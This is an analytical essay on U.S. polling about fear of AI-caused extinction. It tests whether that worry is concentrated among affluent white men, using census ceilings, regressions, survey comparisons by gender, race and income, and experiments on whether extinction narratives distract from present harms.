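*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) includes census estimates for 2021 that give a reasonable figure for the numerator of this fraction. They put 48.8% of people as male, 61.3% as white and not Hispanic, and 42.0% as having household incomes of $100,000 or more. Multiplying the three gives 12.6%, close to the rough 12% for likely voters in AIPI's poll. This treats the traits as unrelated, but white households have higher incomes on average than Black and Hispanic ones, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. If half of white men lived in households with that income,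 it would be 15%.

Two surveys by research organisations in 2023 add figures for adults as a whole. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47.9% of American adults in the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities set time limits in its April 2023 poll and got much lower figures. It estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. Only 4% named AI as the single most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

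| Answer | Share of the public | Ceiling if affluent white men are 12.6% | Ceiling if they are 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 73% | 17% | 21% |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction (AIMS, 2023) | 47.9% | 26% | 31% |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, June 2025) | 43% | 29% | 35% |
| High risk of extinction (ABC News, October 2026) | 33% | 38% | 45% |
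| Extinction is likely (The Argument, 2026) | 27% | 47% | 56% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% | 57% | 68% |
| Chose AI among up to three causes (YouGov, August 2025) | 16% | 79% | 94% |
| At least moderately likely within ten years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% | None | None |
| Named AI as the likeliest cause (Rethink Priorities) | 4% | None | None |

On the census-based figures, affluent white men still can't be a majority of the broadly worried people in the first four rows, but The Argument's poll is borderline. To be a majority there, they would have to make up more than 13.5% of registered voters, which is possible, and nearly all of them would have to think extinction likely, which isn't plausible.

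For the smallest groups, there is no useful upper limit on the share who could be affluent white men. If 6% of people named AI as one of the country's most important issues, for example, all of them could in principle be affluent white men. The privilege claim could therefore be true of a small, committed minority even though it isn't true of the broadly worried public. But this doesn't show that affluent white men do dominate such a group. For them to make up half of the 4% who named AI as the most likely cause, about 16% of affluent white men would have had to name it, compared with about 2% of everyone else.

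All of these ceilings are far above any likely value, because reaching them would require every affluent white man to worry. If affluent white men chose AI from YouGov's list as often as the whole top income band did (21%), they would be about 17% of the people who chose it, not 79%.

If affluence is defined more strictly, affluent white men are even less able to make up most of the worried. The richest tenth of white men are about 3% of adults, so even if all of them were worried, they would be a majority of the worried only if fewer than 6% of adults counted as worried.

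### Studies that estimate several traits at once

Traits such as race and income are correlated, so a gap between rich and poor may partly be a gap between white people and others. A multiple regression can separate the two by estimating how much an answer changes with one trait among people who are alike on the other traits in the model.

Rethink Priorities measured the outcomes closest to the privilege claim, because it asked directly about extinction. It analysed answers from 2,444 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, using multilevel regression and poststratification. The regression estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, household income, education, party and state, and predicts answers for every combination of those traits, such as young white men with degrees and high incomes. Poststratification then averages the predictions, weighting each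 by the number of Americans with that combination.

The method therefore produces an intermediate figure for affluent white men, but Rethink Priorities describes its findings one trait at a time. Older people were less likely than younger people to think extinction from AI at all likely. About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the likeliest cause of extinction. Men's answers differed from women's in a similar way, which suggests that men were somewhat more likely to name AI. This gives some support to the privilege claim, though very few people gave that answer.

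In the same poll, people also said how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects in general. Most (72%) worried only a little or not at all, and answers were similar across groups. People with higher incomes were slightly more likely to worry "a little" rather than not at all.

Prolific samples include few affluent people. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compared 1,510 Prolific members with 1,099 people from panels that matched the census more closely, both surveyed in late 2024. Only 6% of the Prolific sample had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39% in the census figures. If Rethink Priorities' sample had the same mix, it included about 150 people with such incomes, of whom roughly 50 were white men. Its estimates for affluent white men would then depend heavily on how similar those men were to everyone else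 in the model.

The Prolific members also saw AI as less of a threat, averaging 4.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.72 in the other sample. The scale covers harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations, not extinction. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI didn't explain the gap. Rethink Priorities' estimates of 4%, 9% and 22% could therefore be too low, which would make the ceilings based on them too high. Rethink Priorities checked one possible bias by weighting its sample for how often people use the internet, and the estimates hardly changed.

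A one-off supplement to the AIMS survey, completed by 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, comes closer to a regression on views about extinction itself. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) combines three statements into an "AI Risk" index: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems (reverse-scored), and that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. It then uses demographic traits to predict this index and seven others. The most consistent predictors across the eight were age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to stories about AI.

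Race and income are not on that list, but this is only mild evidence against the privilege claim. Several of the indices concern other subjects, such as whether AI systems have minds, and a trait could predict the AI Risk index without predicting those. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that income may help explain attitudes to risk.

Bullock and colleagues used the same supplement to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI. Their models include extinction only as one of four statements in a measure of perceived risk. The other three are about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

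Two other studies look at concern about particular uses and effects of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024 about eight possibilities, including job losses, faked election material, phone scams and robots teaching small children. None was close to extinction; the nearest was that robots could become sentient or conscious. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and tools on reasoning, analysed ratings of 16 concerns by 403 people in October 2025.

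| Study and outcome | Sample | Woman | White | Higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues: slowing AI development | 1,098 | +0.14 | +0.11, compared with Asian (could be chance) | +0.03 (could be chance) |
| Bullock and colleagues: banning advanced AI | 1,098 | +0.17 | +0.14, compared with Asian | +0.07 |
| Palm and colleagues: average of eight concerns | 1,189 | +0.27 (p = 0.001) | −0.06, compared with all others (p = 0.495) | +0.04 per income band (p = 0.014) |
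| Travis M.: average of 16 concerns | 403 | +0.25 (p = 0.008) | Not in the model | No clear effect |

(The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the trait made no difference. The first two rows are in standard deviations and come from models without measures of trust or perceived risk. The third row is in points on a scale from 1 to 7 and the last apparently in points from 0 to 4, so the sizes aren't comparable between studies.)

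Women were more worried or more supportive of restrictions in every row, which is the opposite of what the privilege claim predicts. But none of these outcomes is about extinction, and women usually answer general AI questions more negatively than men.

The positive figures for white respondents in the first two rows compare them with Asian Americans, of whom there were only about 70 in the sample, so they are weak evidence about white people in particular. After allowing for differences in group size, white, Black and Hispanic respondents were each about 0.3 standard deviations more supportive of a ban than Asian Americans, and hardly differed from one another. Palm and colleagues compared white people with everyone else and found almost no difference in concern.

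Income is the only trait that gives the privilege claim some support. People with higher incomes were slightly more supportive of bans and slightly more concerned about the eight possibilities. Travis M. found no clear effect of either household income or social class, but the model included both, which weakens this evidence. When two predictors measure much the same thing, each can look unimportant even if they matter together.

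One item in Clearer Thinking's study also comes close to asking about extinction. It described a superintelligent AI that far surpasses humans and might harm humanity, and about half of the participants also read that such an AI could end all life on Earth if it went wrong. Women tended to be more concerned than men about autonomous weapons and about inequality (r = 0.17 for both, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For superintelligence, only spirituality had a correlation with concern above the study's reporting threshold of 0.15. This fits YouGov's finding that the gender gap is smaller on extinction, although the study would not have reported a gender correlation of 0.1.

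*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reports coefficients that allow a rough estimate of how perceived risk varies with income. If richer people support bans partly because they see more risk in AI, adding perceived risk to the model should reduce the income coefficient for bans. In the version that measures trust in government with a single question, that coefficient falls from 0.09 to 0.06, and perceived risk has a coefficient of 0.61. Dividing the drop of 0.03 by 0.61 gives about 0.05. So among people alike on the other traits and on trust, those whose incomes were one standard deviation higher saw about 0.05 standard deviations more risk.

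The same calculation gives a difference of about zero between women and men, and between white people and Asian Americans. This is the closest these studies come to estimating differences by all three traits on a measure that includes extinction, and only a very small effect of income fits the privilege claim. The calculation is approximate because the published coefficients have only two decimals. It also holds trust in AI constant, so if women see more risk in AI because they trust it less, the calculation would miss that part of the gender gap.

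### Why a regression can still miss the group

The coefficients in the table describe separate traits. A model of that kind has the form

worry = baseline + effect of being a man + effect of being white + effect of being affluent

The model adds the three effects to the baseline to predict how many affluent white men are worried. In the invented example, all three effects are zero, so the model would predict 40%, when the real figure is 50%. A bigger sample would reduce the margin of error, but the prediction would still be about 40%.

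In Palm and colleagues' model, being a man lowers concern by 0.27 points and each step up in income raises it by 0.04, so it takes about seven steps to offset the gender difference. The median respondent was in the $40,000–49,000 band, which suggests steps of about $10,000. If so, the model predicts that a white man with a household income of about $115,000 is as concerned as an otherwise similar white woman with $45,000. It doesn't show whether actual affluent white men fit this prediction.

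These coefficients are also differences between people with the same attitudes and experience, because the model controls for trust in science, views on innovation and use of tools such as ChatGPT. If men are less concerned partly because they use AI more, the gap between the average man and the average woman is larger than 0.27.

To check whether affluent white men differ from the sum of the separate effects of gender, race and income, a researcher has to add interaction terms, which are extra effects for people with two or all three of the traits. Those effects are very hard to measure. With eight groups of equal size, the margin of error on the three-way interaction is four times the margin on the difference between men and women. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, the margin on the three-way interaction would have been about 30 percentage points.

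The privilege claim requires affluent white men to worry more than other people, whether because the effects of the three traits add up or because the traits interact. A researcher can test that by comparing affluent white men with everyone else.

### Data that could settle it

Anyone with statistical software can make this comparison for 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have put the data from their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* online, including the supplement. The supplement has each respondent's gender, race and income, along with their responses to the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction and to a repeat of YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

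The supplement is too small to give a precise answer. About 130 of its 1,099 respondents would be affluent white men if the three traits were unrelated in the sample. The AIMS weights are fairly even, with a design effect of 1.07 in the 2024 survey. At that value, the margin of error on the difference between affluent white men and everybody else is 9 to 10 points. The data could be used to detect or rule out a 20-point difference, but not a 5-point one. The separate columns can't be used to detect or rule out even a 20-point difference.

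A survey with equally even weights would need about 3,700 respondents, including about 470 affluent white men, to bring the margin down to 5 points. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, it would need about 6,500. Even then, if the true difference were exactly 5 points, the measured difference would exceed the margin only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require twice as many respondents, about 7,600 with the more even weights or 13,000 with the less even ones. A pollster could interview fewer people in total by oversampling affluent white men.

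YouGov's survey of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 was already large enough to compare affluent white men with everybody else. If YouGov knows those respondents' incomes, it could publish results for affluent white men, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the two groups.

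## Do women, minorities and poorer people put other AI harms ahead of extinction?

Americans as a whole put several other harms from AI ahead of extinction, but there is little evidence on whether women, minorities and poorer people do so more than affluent white men. Critics can fairly reply to the polls on extinction that groups equally concerned about it could still differ in how much they worry about a biased hiring system, a cloned voice on the phone or a lost job.

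The argument that present harms should come first has reached scientific journals and legislators. *Big bang, low bar* describes a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a similar warning from the UK House of Lords and adds that wealthy parties in the global North who stress extinction risk overlook people who are already suffering. Many of those people live in countries that none of these polls cover.

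### What the public as a whole puts first

Few people rank AI high among the issues they care about. Jain reports that 6% of registered voters in The Argument's 2026 poll named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but did not put it in their top two. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to name AI (roughly 7%, compared with 5% or 6%).

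Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a voter who picked the cost of living and health care might have put AI third. The result is also weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because the 6% covers every kind of concern about AI. Voters who fear for their jobs or their privacy mostly left AI out of their top two as well.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make a related argument about mobilising the public in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They say that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily see themselves in a story about extinction, but that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this argument.

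In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity was the greater concern, and 33% said autonomous AI agents were. The two answers differ in who or what causes the harm, so the results don't rank types of harm. The first answer would include a terrorist who uses AI to design a plague, which could in principle cause extinction. Neither answer mentions bias, fraud or jobs.

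The Clearer Thinking study provides a fuller ranking. Travis M. ordered its 16 concerns by how worried participants were about each on average:

| Rank | Concern | Rank | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | 9 | Plagiarism |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | 11 | Inequality |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 12 | People using AI secretly |
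| 5 | Concentration of power | 13 | Superintelligence |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | 14 | Low-quality content |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | 15 | Relationships with AI |
| 8 | Ideological bias | 16 | Suffering of AI systems |

People were clearly more concerned about misinformation, scams and surveillance by authoritarian governments than about superintelligence, the item closest to extinction. Discrimination and inequality, which critics often mention, ranked only two or three places above superintelligence. The exact order in the middle of the table is uncertain because many neighbouring items have overlapping margins of error. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about every item except the suffering of AI systems.

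People who worried more about one harm also tended to worry more about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. This doesn't show which harm each person would tackle first, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fall into two separate camps, one afraid of superintelligence and the other of discrimination.

The order is similar when people describe their worries in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues found that, among respondents who rated AI's risks to society as high, 27% mentioned the erosion of human skills and connections, 18% the effect on accurate information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. Respondents mentioned control about as often as misinformation, but those worried about control may have been thinking of slow regulation rather than extinction.

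Whether people put extinction first also depends on whether they rank risks by likelihood or by impact. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 AI risks on both. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging.

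Many other polls ask about a present harm without asking about extinction. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation in the United States. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70% of adults said AI would cut jobs. These results can't be ranked against answers about extinction from other polls. The ABC News poll of October 2026 included job loss and extinction in one list, and about twice as many people gave a high risk rating to the loss of many jobs as to extinction.

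### Priorities by gender, race and income

If the privilege claim is about priorities, it is true only if affluent white men put extinction ahead of present harms and other people do the reverse, or if the two groups at least differ clearly in that direction.

Clearer Thinking's study hints that women and men may rank AI harms differently. Being a woman had a correlation of 0.17 with worrying about inequality, which means women worried more than men by about a third of a standard deviation. The correlation with worrying about superintelligence was too small for the study to report. Inequality ranked only two places above superintelligence overall, so men could have put superintelligence above inequality while women put it below. But the unreported correlation could be anything from zero to just under 0.15, and if it was close to 0.15, women's order would hardly differ from men's.

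The study reports no gender difference above its threshold in worry about discrimination. But conservatives were somewhat less worried than progressives about both discrimination (r = −0.16) and inequality (r = −0.22).

Household income had no reportable correlation with any of the 16 concerns, including jobs and inequality. Poorer people therefore didn't worry much more than richer people about the harms that critics expect to hurt them most. A modest difference is still possible, because a correlation just below 0.15 would mean a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the poorer and richer halves of the sample.

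Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American adults and AI experts in 2024 and found that 55% of each group were extremely or very concerned about bias. Among the experts, women were far more worried than men about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about job losses. This fits the critics' argument about the people who work on AI. But the gap between female and male experts is a poor guide to how women and men differ in the general public, so Pew's evidence on bias is mostly useful for the public as a whole.

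The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of data on race. Clearer Thinking didn't test for differences by race, and Kennedy and colleagues don't split people's reasons for rating AI's risks as high by race. A survey would need to ask Black, Hispanic, Asian and white people about both extinction and discrimination, then compare how each group ranks them.

The closest result on how important AI is to different racial groups comes from a June 2026 poll in which AIPI asked voters whether AI would become a more important political issue. Similar shares of White and Black voters (76% and 75%) and of men and women (76% and 72%) said it would. But people can expect an issue to become more important in politics without caring about it themselves.

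### Does worry become support for safety rules?

Support for rules also indicates whether people care about a risk, because rules have drawbacks. AIPI asked likely voters about many proposals to regulate advanced AI. It campaigns for such regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. In one question, 84% agreed that there "is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it. That statement combines two claims and includes no counterargument.

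Most of AIPI's policy questions are more balanced and give arguments or options on both sides. In its polling, 65% supported a formal safety review of advanced AI models before release. Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found even more support for a related idea in September 2026, when 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. So AIPI's interest in the result doesn't seem to explain why a majority supports safety rules. A slanted question would also distort the gaps between groups only if it swayed some groups more than others.

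The poll's results for men and women depend on the type of question. The margins below use the design effect implied by AIPI's stated margin of error.

| Option in AIPI's June 2026 poll | Men | Women | Women minus men | Not sure (men, women) | Share of those who took a side (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support government safety testing | 64% | 55% | −9 (±8) | 14%, 22% | 74%, 71% |
| Support formal safety review | 69% | 61% | −8 (±8) | 10%, 20% | 77%, 77% |
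| Safety review, not a focus on AI opportunity | 66% | 71% | +5 (±8) | 9%, 15% | 73%, 84% |
| Safety review, not light-touch oversight | 65% | 71% | +6 (±8) | 8%, 15% | 71%, 84% |
| Government-led standards, not company-led | 61% | 63% | +2 (±8) | 9%, 18% | 67%, 77% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, not no regulation | 58% | 68% | +10 (±8) | 16%, 22% | 69%, 87% |

Men's support for formal review was 8 points higher than women's, a gap right at its margin of error. The gap comes entirely from more women being undecided. Twice as many women as men were not sure, a 10-point difference that is well outside its 6-point margin of error. Opposition was about the same, at 21% of men and 18% of women. Among those who took a side, 77% of both men and women supported the review.

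Asked to choose between a safety review and light-touch oversight, women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to choose the review, a gap within the margin of error. But 27% of men preferred light-touch oversight, compared with 14% of women, and that 13-point gap exceeds its 7-point margin of error.

The gender gap in support moved by 14 points between the two questions, from men leading by 8 to women leading by 6. The margin of error on that change would be about 11 points if different people had answered each question. It is probably smaller because the same people answered both, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

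The question format can explain this. Respondents asked to support or oppose a single policy have to judge it alone, and those who have never heard of it can easily answer "not sure." Respondents choosing between two policies can see the alternative, which here was to rely mostly on companies to test their own models and to step in mainly after problems occurred. Once women saw that alternative, their support for the review rose from 61% to 71%, as fewer were unsure and fewer rejected it. Support among men fell from 69% to 65%, perhaps because some who could accept a review preferred light-touch oversight.

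The rest of the poll mostly fits this account. AIPI asked about eight policies, and on all eight more men than women were in favour and more women than men were unsure. Six other questions offered a choice between stricter and looser oversight of AI, and on four of them more women than men chose stricter oversight.

The exceptions show that a question's content matters too. More men (80%) than women (76%) chose safety guardrails over no regulation, since few people of either sex wanted no regulation. Fewer women than men supported shared safety standards with other countries (48% against 62%), and leaving out the undecided doesn't remove that gap. The two questions about review also differed in wording. One mentioned a possible White House executive order, and the other compared the review to the approval of new drugs. AIPI didn't assign the formats at random, so the poll can't separate the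 effects of format and wording.

In the same poll, 65% of women were concerned about AI, compared with 47% of men. Answers to the two-option questions suggest that this concern often turns into support for rules, though the eight support-or-oppose questions alone could give the opposite impression.

### Safety rules by race and education

The gap between white and Black voters is wider and depends less on the format. AIPI doesn't break its results down by income, so the table also compares people with and without a bachelor's degree, which is only a rough stand-in for income.

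| Option in AIPI's June 2026 poll | White | Black | Black minus white | Degree | No degree | No degree minus degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support formal safety review | 70% | 50% | −20 (±11) | 68% | 63% | −5 (±9) |
| Safety review, not a focus on AI opportunity | 71% | 63% | −8 (±11) | 75% | 65% | −10 (±8) |
| Safety review, not light-touch oversight | 71% | 55% | −16 (±11) | 72% | 65% | −7 (±8) |
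| Government-led standards, not company-led | 67% | 41% | −26 (±11) | 68% | 58% | −10 (±9) |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, not no regulation | 64% | 54% | −10 (±11) | 63% | 63% | 0 (±9) |

Black voters were twice as likely as white voters to oppose formal review (32% against 16%). "Not sure" answers explain little of the racial gap, because they were almost as common among white voters (15%) as among Black voters (18%). Among those who took a side, 81% of white voters and 61% of Black voters were in favour.

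The same 185 Black respondents answered all five questions, so the rows are not independent evidence. If that group happened to be unusual, every row would be off in the same direction. The figure for formal review among Hispanic respondents is 61%, but with a sample of 55 the margin of error is about 18 points, too wide to establish a difference from white voters.

Black voters' lower support for these rules also doesn't necessarily mean they worry less about losing control of AI. Black and white voters differed by only 6 points on whether that risk is serious and needs action from Congress, a gap that could be due to chance. They differed far more on general concern about AI, with 62% of white voters and 36% of Black voters somewhat or mostly concerned. Black voters' weaker support for safety review could come from lower general concern, distrust of the officials who would run it, or a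 preference for action on other harms. None of AIPI's questions offered an alternative such as testing AI systems for discrimination, so the poll can't show whether Black voters would put that first.

People without degrees were somewhat less supportive of government review, and the gap exceeds its margin of error on two of the five questions. But they weren't less willing to restrict AI in general. When AIPI asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and regulatory guardrails, 25% of those without a degree chose the ban, compared with 13% of those with one, a 12-point gap with a margin of error of about 7 points. If a degree is a reasonable sign of privilege, this is some evidence against the idea that only privileged people want drastic action on advanced AI.

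### Does reading about extinction reduce other worries?

Critics also claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

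The experiment had four groups. Three read five news headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

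The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the adjusted p-values account for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
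| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
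| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimated effects on those ratings are positive, though most are small enough to be due to chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the third experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so any distraction effect was probably small. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second experiment's participants were British, and participants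 in that experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the drop, but it remains unexplained.

Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Even people who had just read about existential threats ranked immediate risks higher.

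*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured people's answers soon after they read five headlines. They didn't test the effect of months of news coverage or study legislators, editors or funders, who have to divide limited time and money between problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

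Hoes and Gilardi report these effects for whole samples, not by gender, race or income. They balanced the samples by gender and have published the data, so other researchers could check whether the headlines affected women and men differently. In the third experiment, that comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale for the impact of immediate risks, twice the margin for the overall effect. The margin would be wider still for affluent white men, because Prolific has few of them.

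## What explains the differences between groups?

Concern about AI varies more by age and AI use than by gender, race or income. In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity, and frequent users of AI were far more concerned than people who never used it. Neither age nor AI use explains much of the small gaps by gender, race and income. The white male effect, the best-known theory of which groups fear which risks, also fits concern about AI poorly.

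### The white male effect

White men see less danger than other people do in many hazards. If the same is true of extinction from AI, they should be the least worried group.

The evidence begins with a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking Americans in the winter of 1992–93, reported in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994). Respondents rated the health risks of 25 hazards, from nuclear waste to suntanning, on a four-point scale. White men gave lower ratings than white women on all 25, and differed significantly from nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress, but the survey included just 214 nonwhite respondents, so it could have missed modest gaps. Slovic told Science News' *Risky Business* that the researchers "just happened to run the data by race and gender".

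The least worried people also tended to be more affluent. Flynn and colleagues compared the 246 white men who gave the lowest risk ratings with everyone else in the sample. Of those men, 32% had household incomes above $50,000, compared with 21% of the others, and 43% had degrees, compared with 26%. They were also more likely to trust the experts who build and run nuclear power plants (63% against 40%). So the least worried people in 1992 were much like the group that is supposed to be most worried about AI.

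Flynn and colleagues chose the 246 by removing the lowest-scoring white men one by one until the average for the remaining white men matched everyone else's. This would eventually work for any group with a lower average, so the claim, often repeated in later papers, that a minority of white men produces the whole effect is partly a result of the method. It is more informative that about 40% of white men scored in this low range, compared with 14% of everyone else.

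*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reports a second national survey. White men again differed from others, but the difference was more complex than it had first seemed.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, proposed that these differences come from people's ideas of a good society. They surveyed 1,844 adults in 2004, including an extra sample of Black respondents, and measured whether people favoured hierarchy or equality, and individualism or solidarity. About half of white men were both hierarchical and individualistic, compared with 8% of Black men. These white men were the least worried about environmental risks. White men who favoured equality and solidarity were about as worried as Black men with the same values. When a regression separated out hierarchical white men, being a woman or being Black no longer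 made a measurable difference to worry about the environment.

In the revised version of the paper, Kahan and colleagues call the mechanism identity-protective cognition, people's tendency to dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten their group's standing. On this account, men who gain status from commerce and industry resist the claim that industry is poisoning people. The theory also predicts that other groups will stand out on other hazards, which the 2004 survey tested with the health risks of abortion. Among white respondents, hierarchical women were the most worried, although white men as a whole were still the least worried of the four groups by race and sex.

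Attitudes to AI only partly fit the white male effect. Women are usually more negative than men on general AI questions, as the effect predicts, but the racial differences are the opposite of what it predicts. In a YouGov survey of 8–11 August 2025, 50% of white, 38% of Hispanic and 29% of Black respondents expected AI to affect society negatively. The gap between white and Black respondents is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 11. On extinction, men and women give similar answers, as do white and Black people, so neither the white male effect nor its reverse is visible.

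Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may worry less about hazards because they run, and profit from, many of the activities that cause them. White men also dominate the ownership and management of AI companies, so if this explanation is right, Black Americans should be warier of AI. They may be warier when the harm would fall on them. Reviewing earlier research, Palm and colleagues cite a finding that Black respondents tended to be more concerned than white ones about AI increasing discrimination based on health risks. But they also call race an inconsistent predictor of attitudes to AI, and cite a study of predictive policing in which Black and white respondents did not differ. Extinction would affect everybody, which may be why people's vulnerability to other harms predicts so little about whether they worry about extinction.

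Kahan's theory is harder to test on AI because it could fit several results. In a blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he argued that white men with hierarchical, individualistic worldviews should worry *more* than others about an activity that threatens their own identity. The theory therefore predicts that these men will be calm about AI if they see it as a triumph of American business, but alarmed if they see it as a threat to their jobs and authority. To test this, a pollster would have to measure people's worldviews and what they think AI threatens before asking about extinction.

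Party is a rough proxy for worldview. In YouGov's survey of 14–16 August 2025, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, the kind of split that identity-protective cognition produces. For AI, the figures were 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans, a gap within its margin of error of about 7 points. The limit of three choices per person may explain part of that gap, because most Democrats used one of theirs on climate change.

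The parties may since have moved apart. In early 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. By September, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned that AI would do so. If that split lasts, it could create a white male effect in concern about extinction where there was none, because white men are more conservative than the country as a whole.

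### Age

In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity. A gap that wide can make one group look more worried than another merely because it is younger. Suppose two groups have identical views at every age, but group A is young and group B is old. The figures for the youngest and oldest people below come from the poll, and the rest are invented:

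| Age | Concerned | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 30–64 | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| **All ages** | | **47% concerned** | **43% concerned** |

Group A appears more worried than group B by 4 to 5 percentage points. To remove the effect of age, an analyst can count each person under 30 in group A as half a person and each person aged 65 or over as two. Group A then has the same mix of ages as group B, its figure falls to 43%, and the gap disappears.

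Real groups differ less in age than these two. Age could account for about 1 point of the 4-point gap between Hispanic and white adults on YouGov's list of causes. Women are slightly older than men on average because they live longer, so adjusting for age would make them look a little more worried relative to men, probably by no more than a point. The income gap is hard to attribute to age, because students, who are in the most worried age group, and retired people, who are in the least worried, both tend to have low incomes.

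The age gap persisted in August 2025. On the list question, 21% of people under 30 chose AI, compared with 18% of those aged 30–44, 15% of those 45–64 and 11% of those 65 and over. The 10-point gap between the youngest and the oldest exceeds its margin of error of about 8 points. The young were roughly twice as worried as the old, as they were in 2023.

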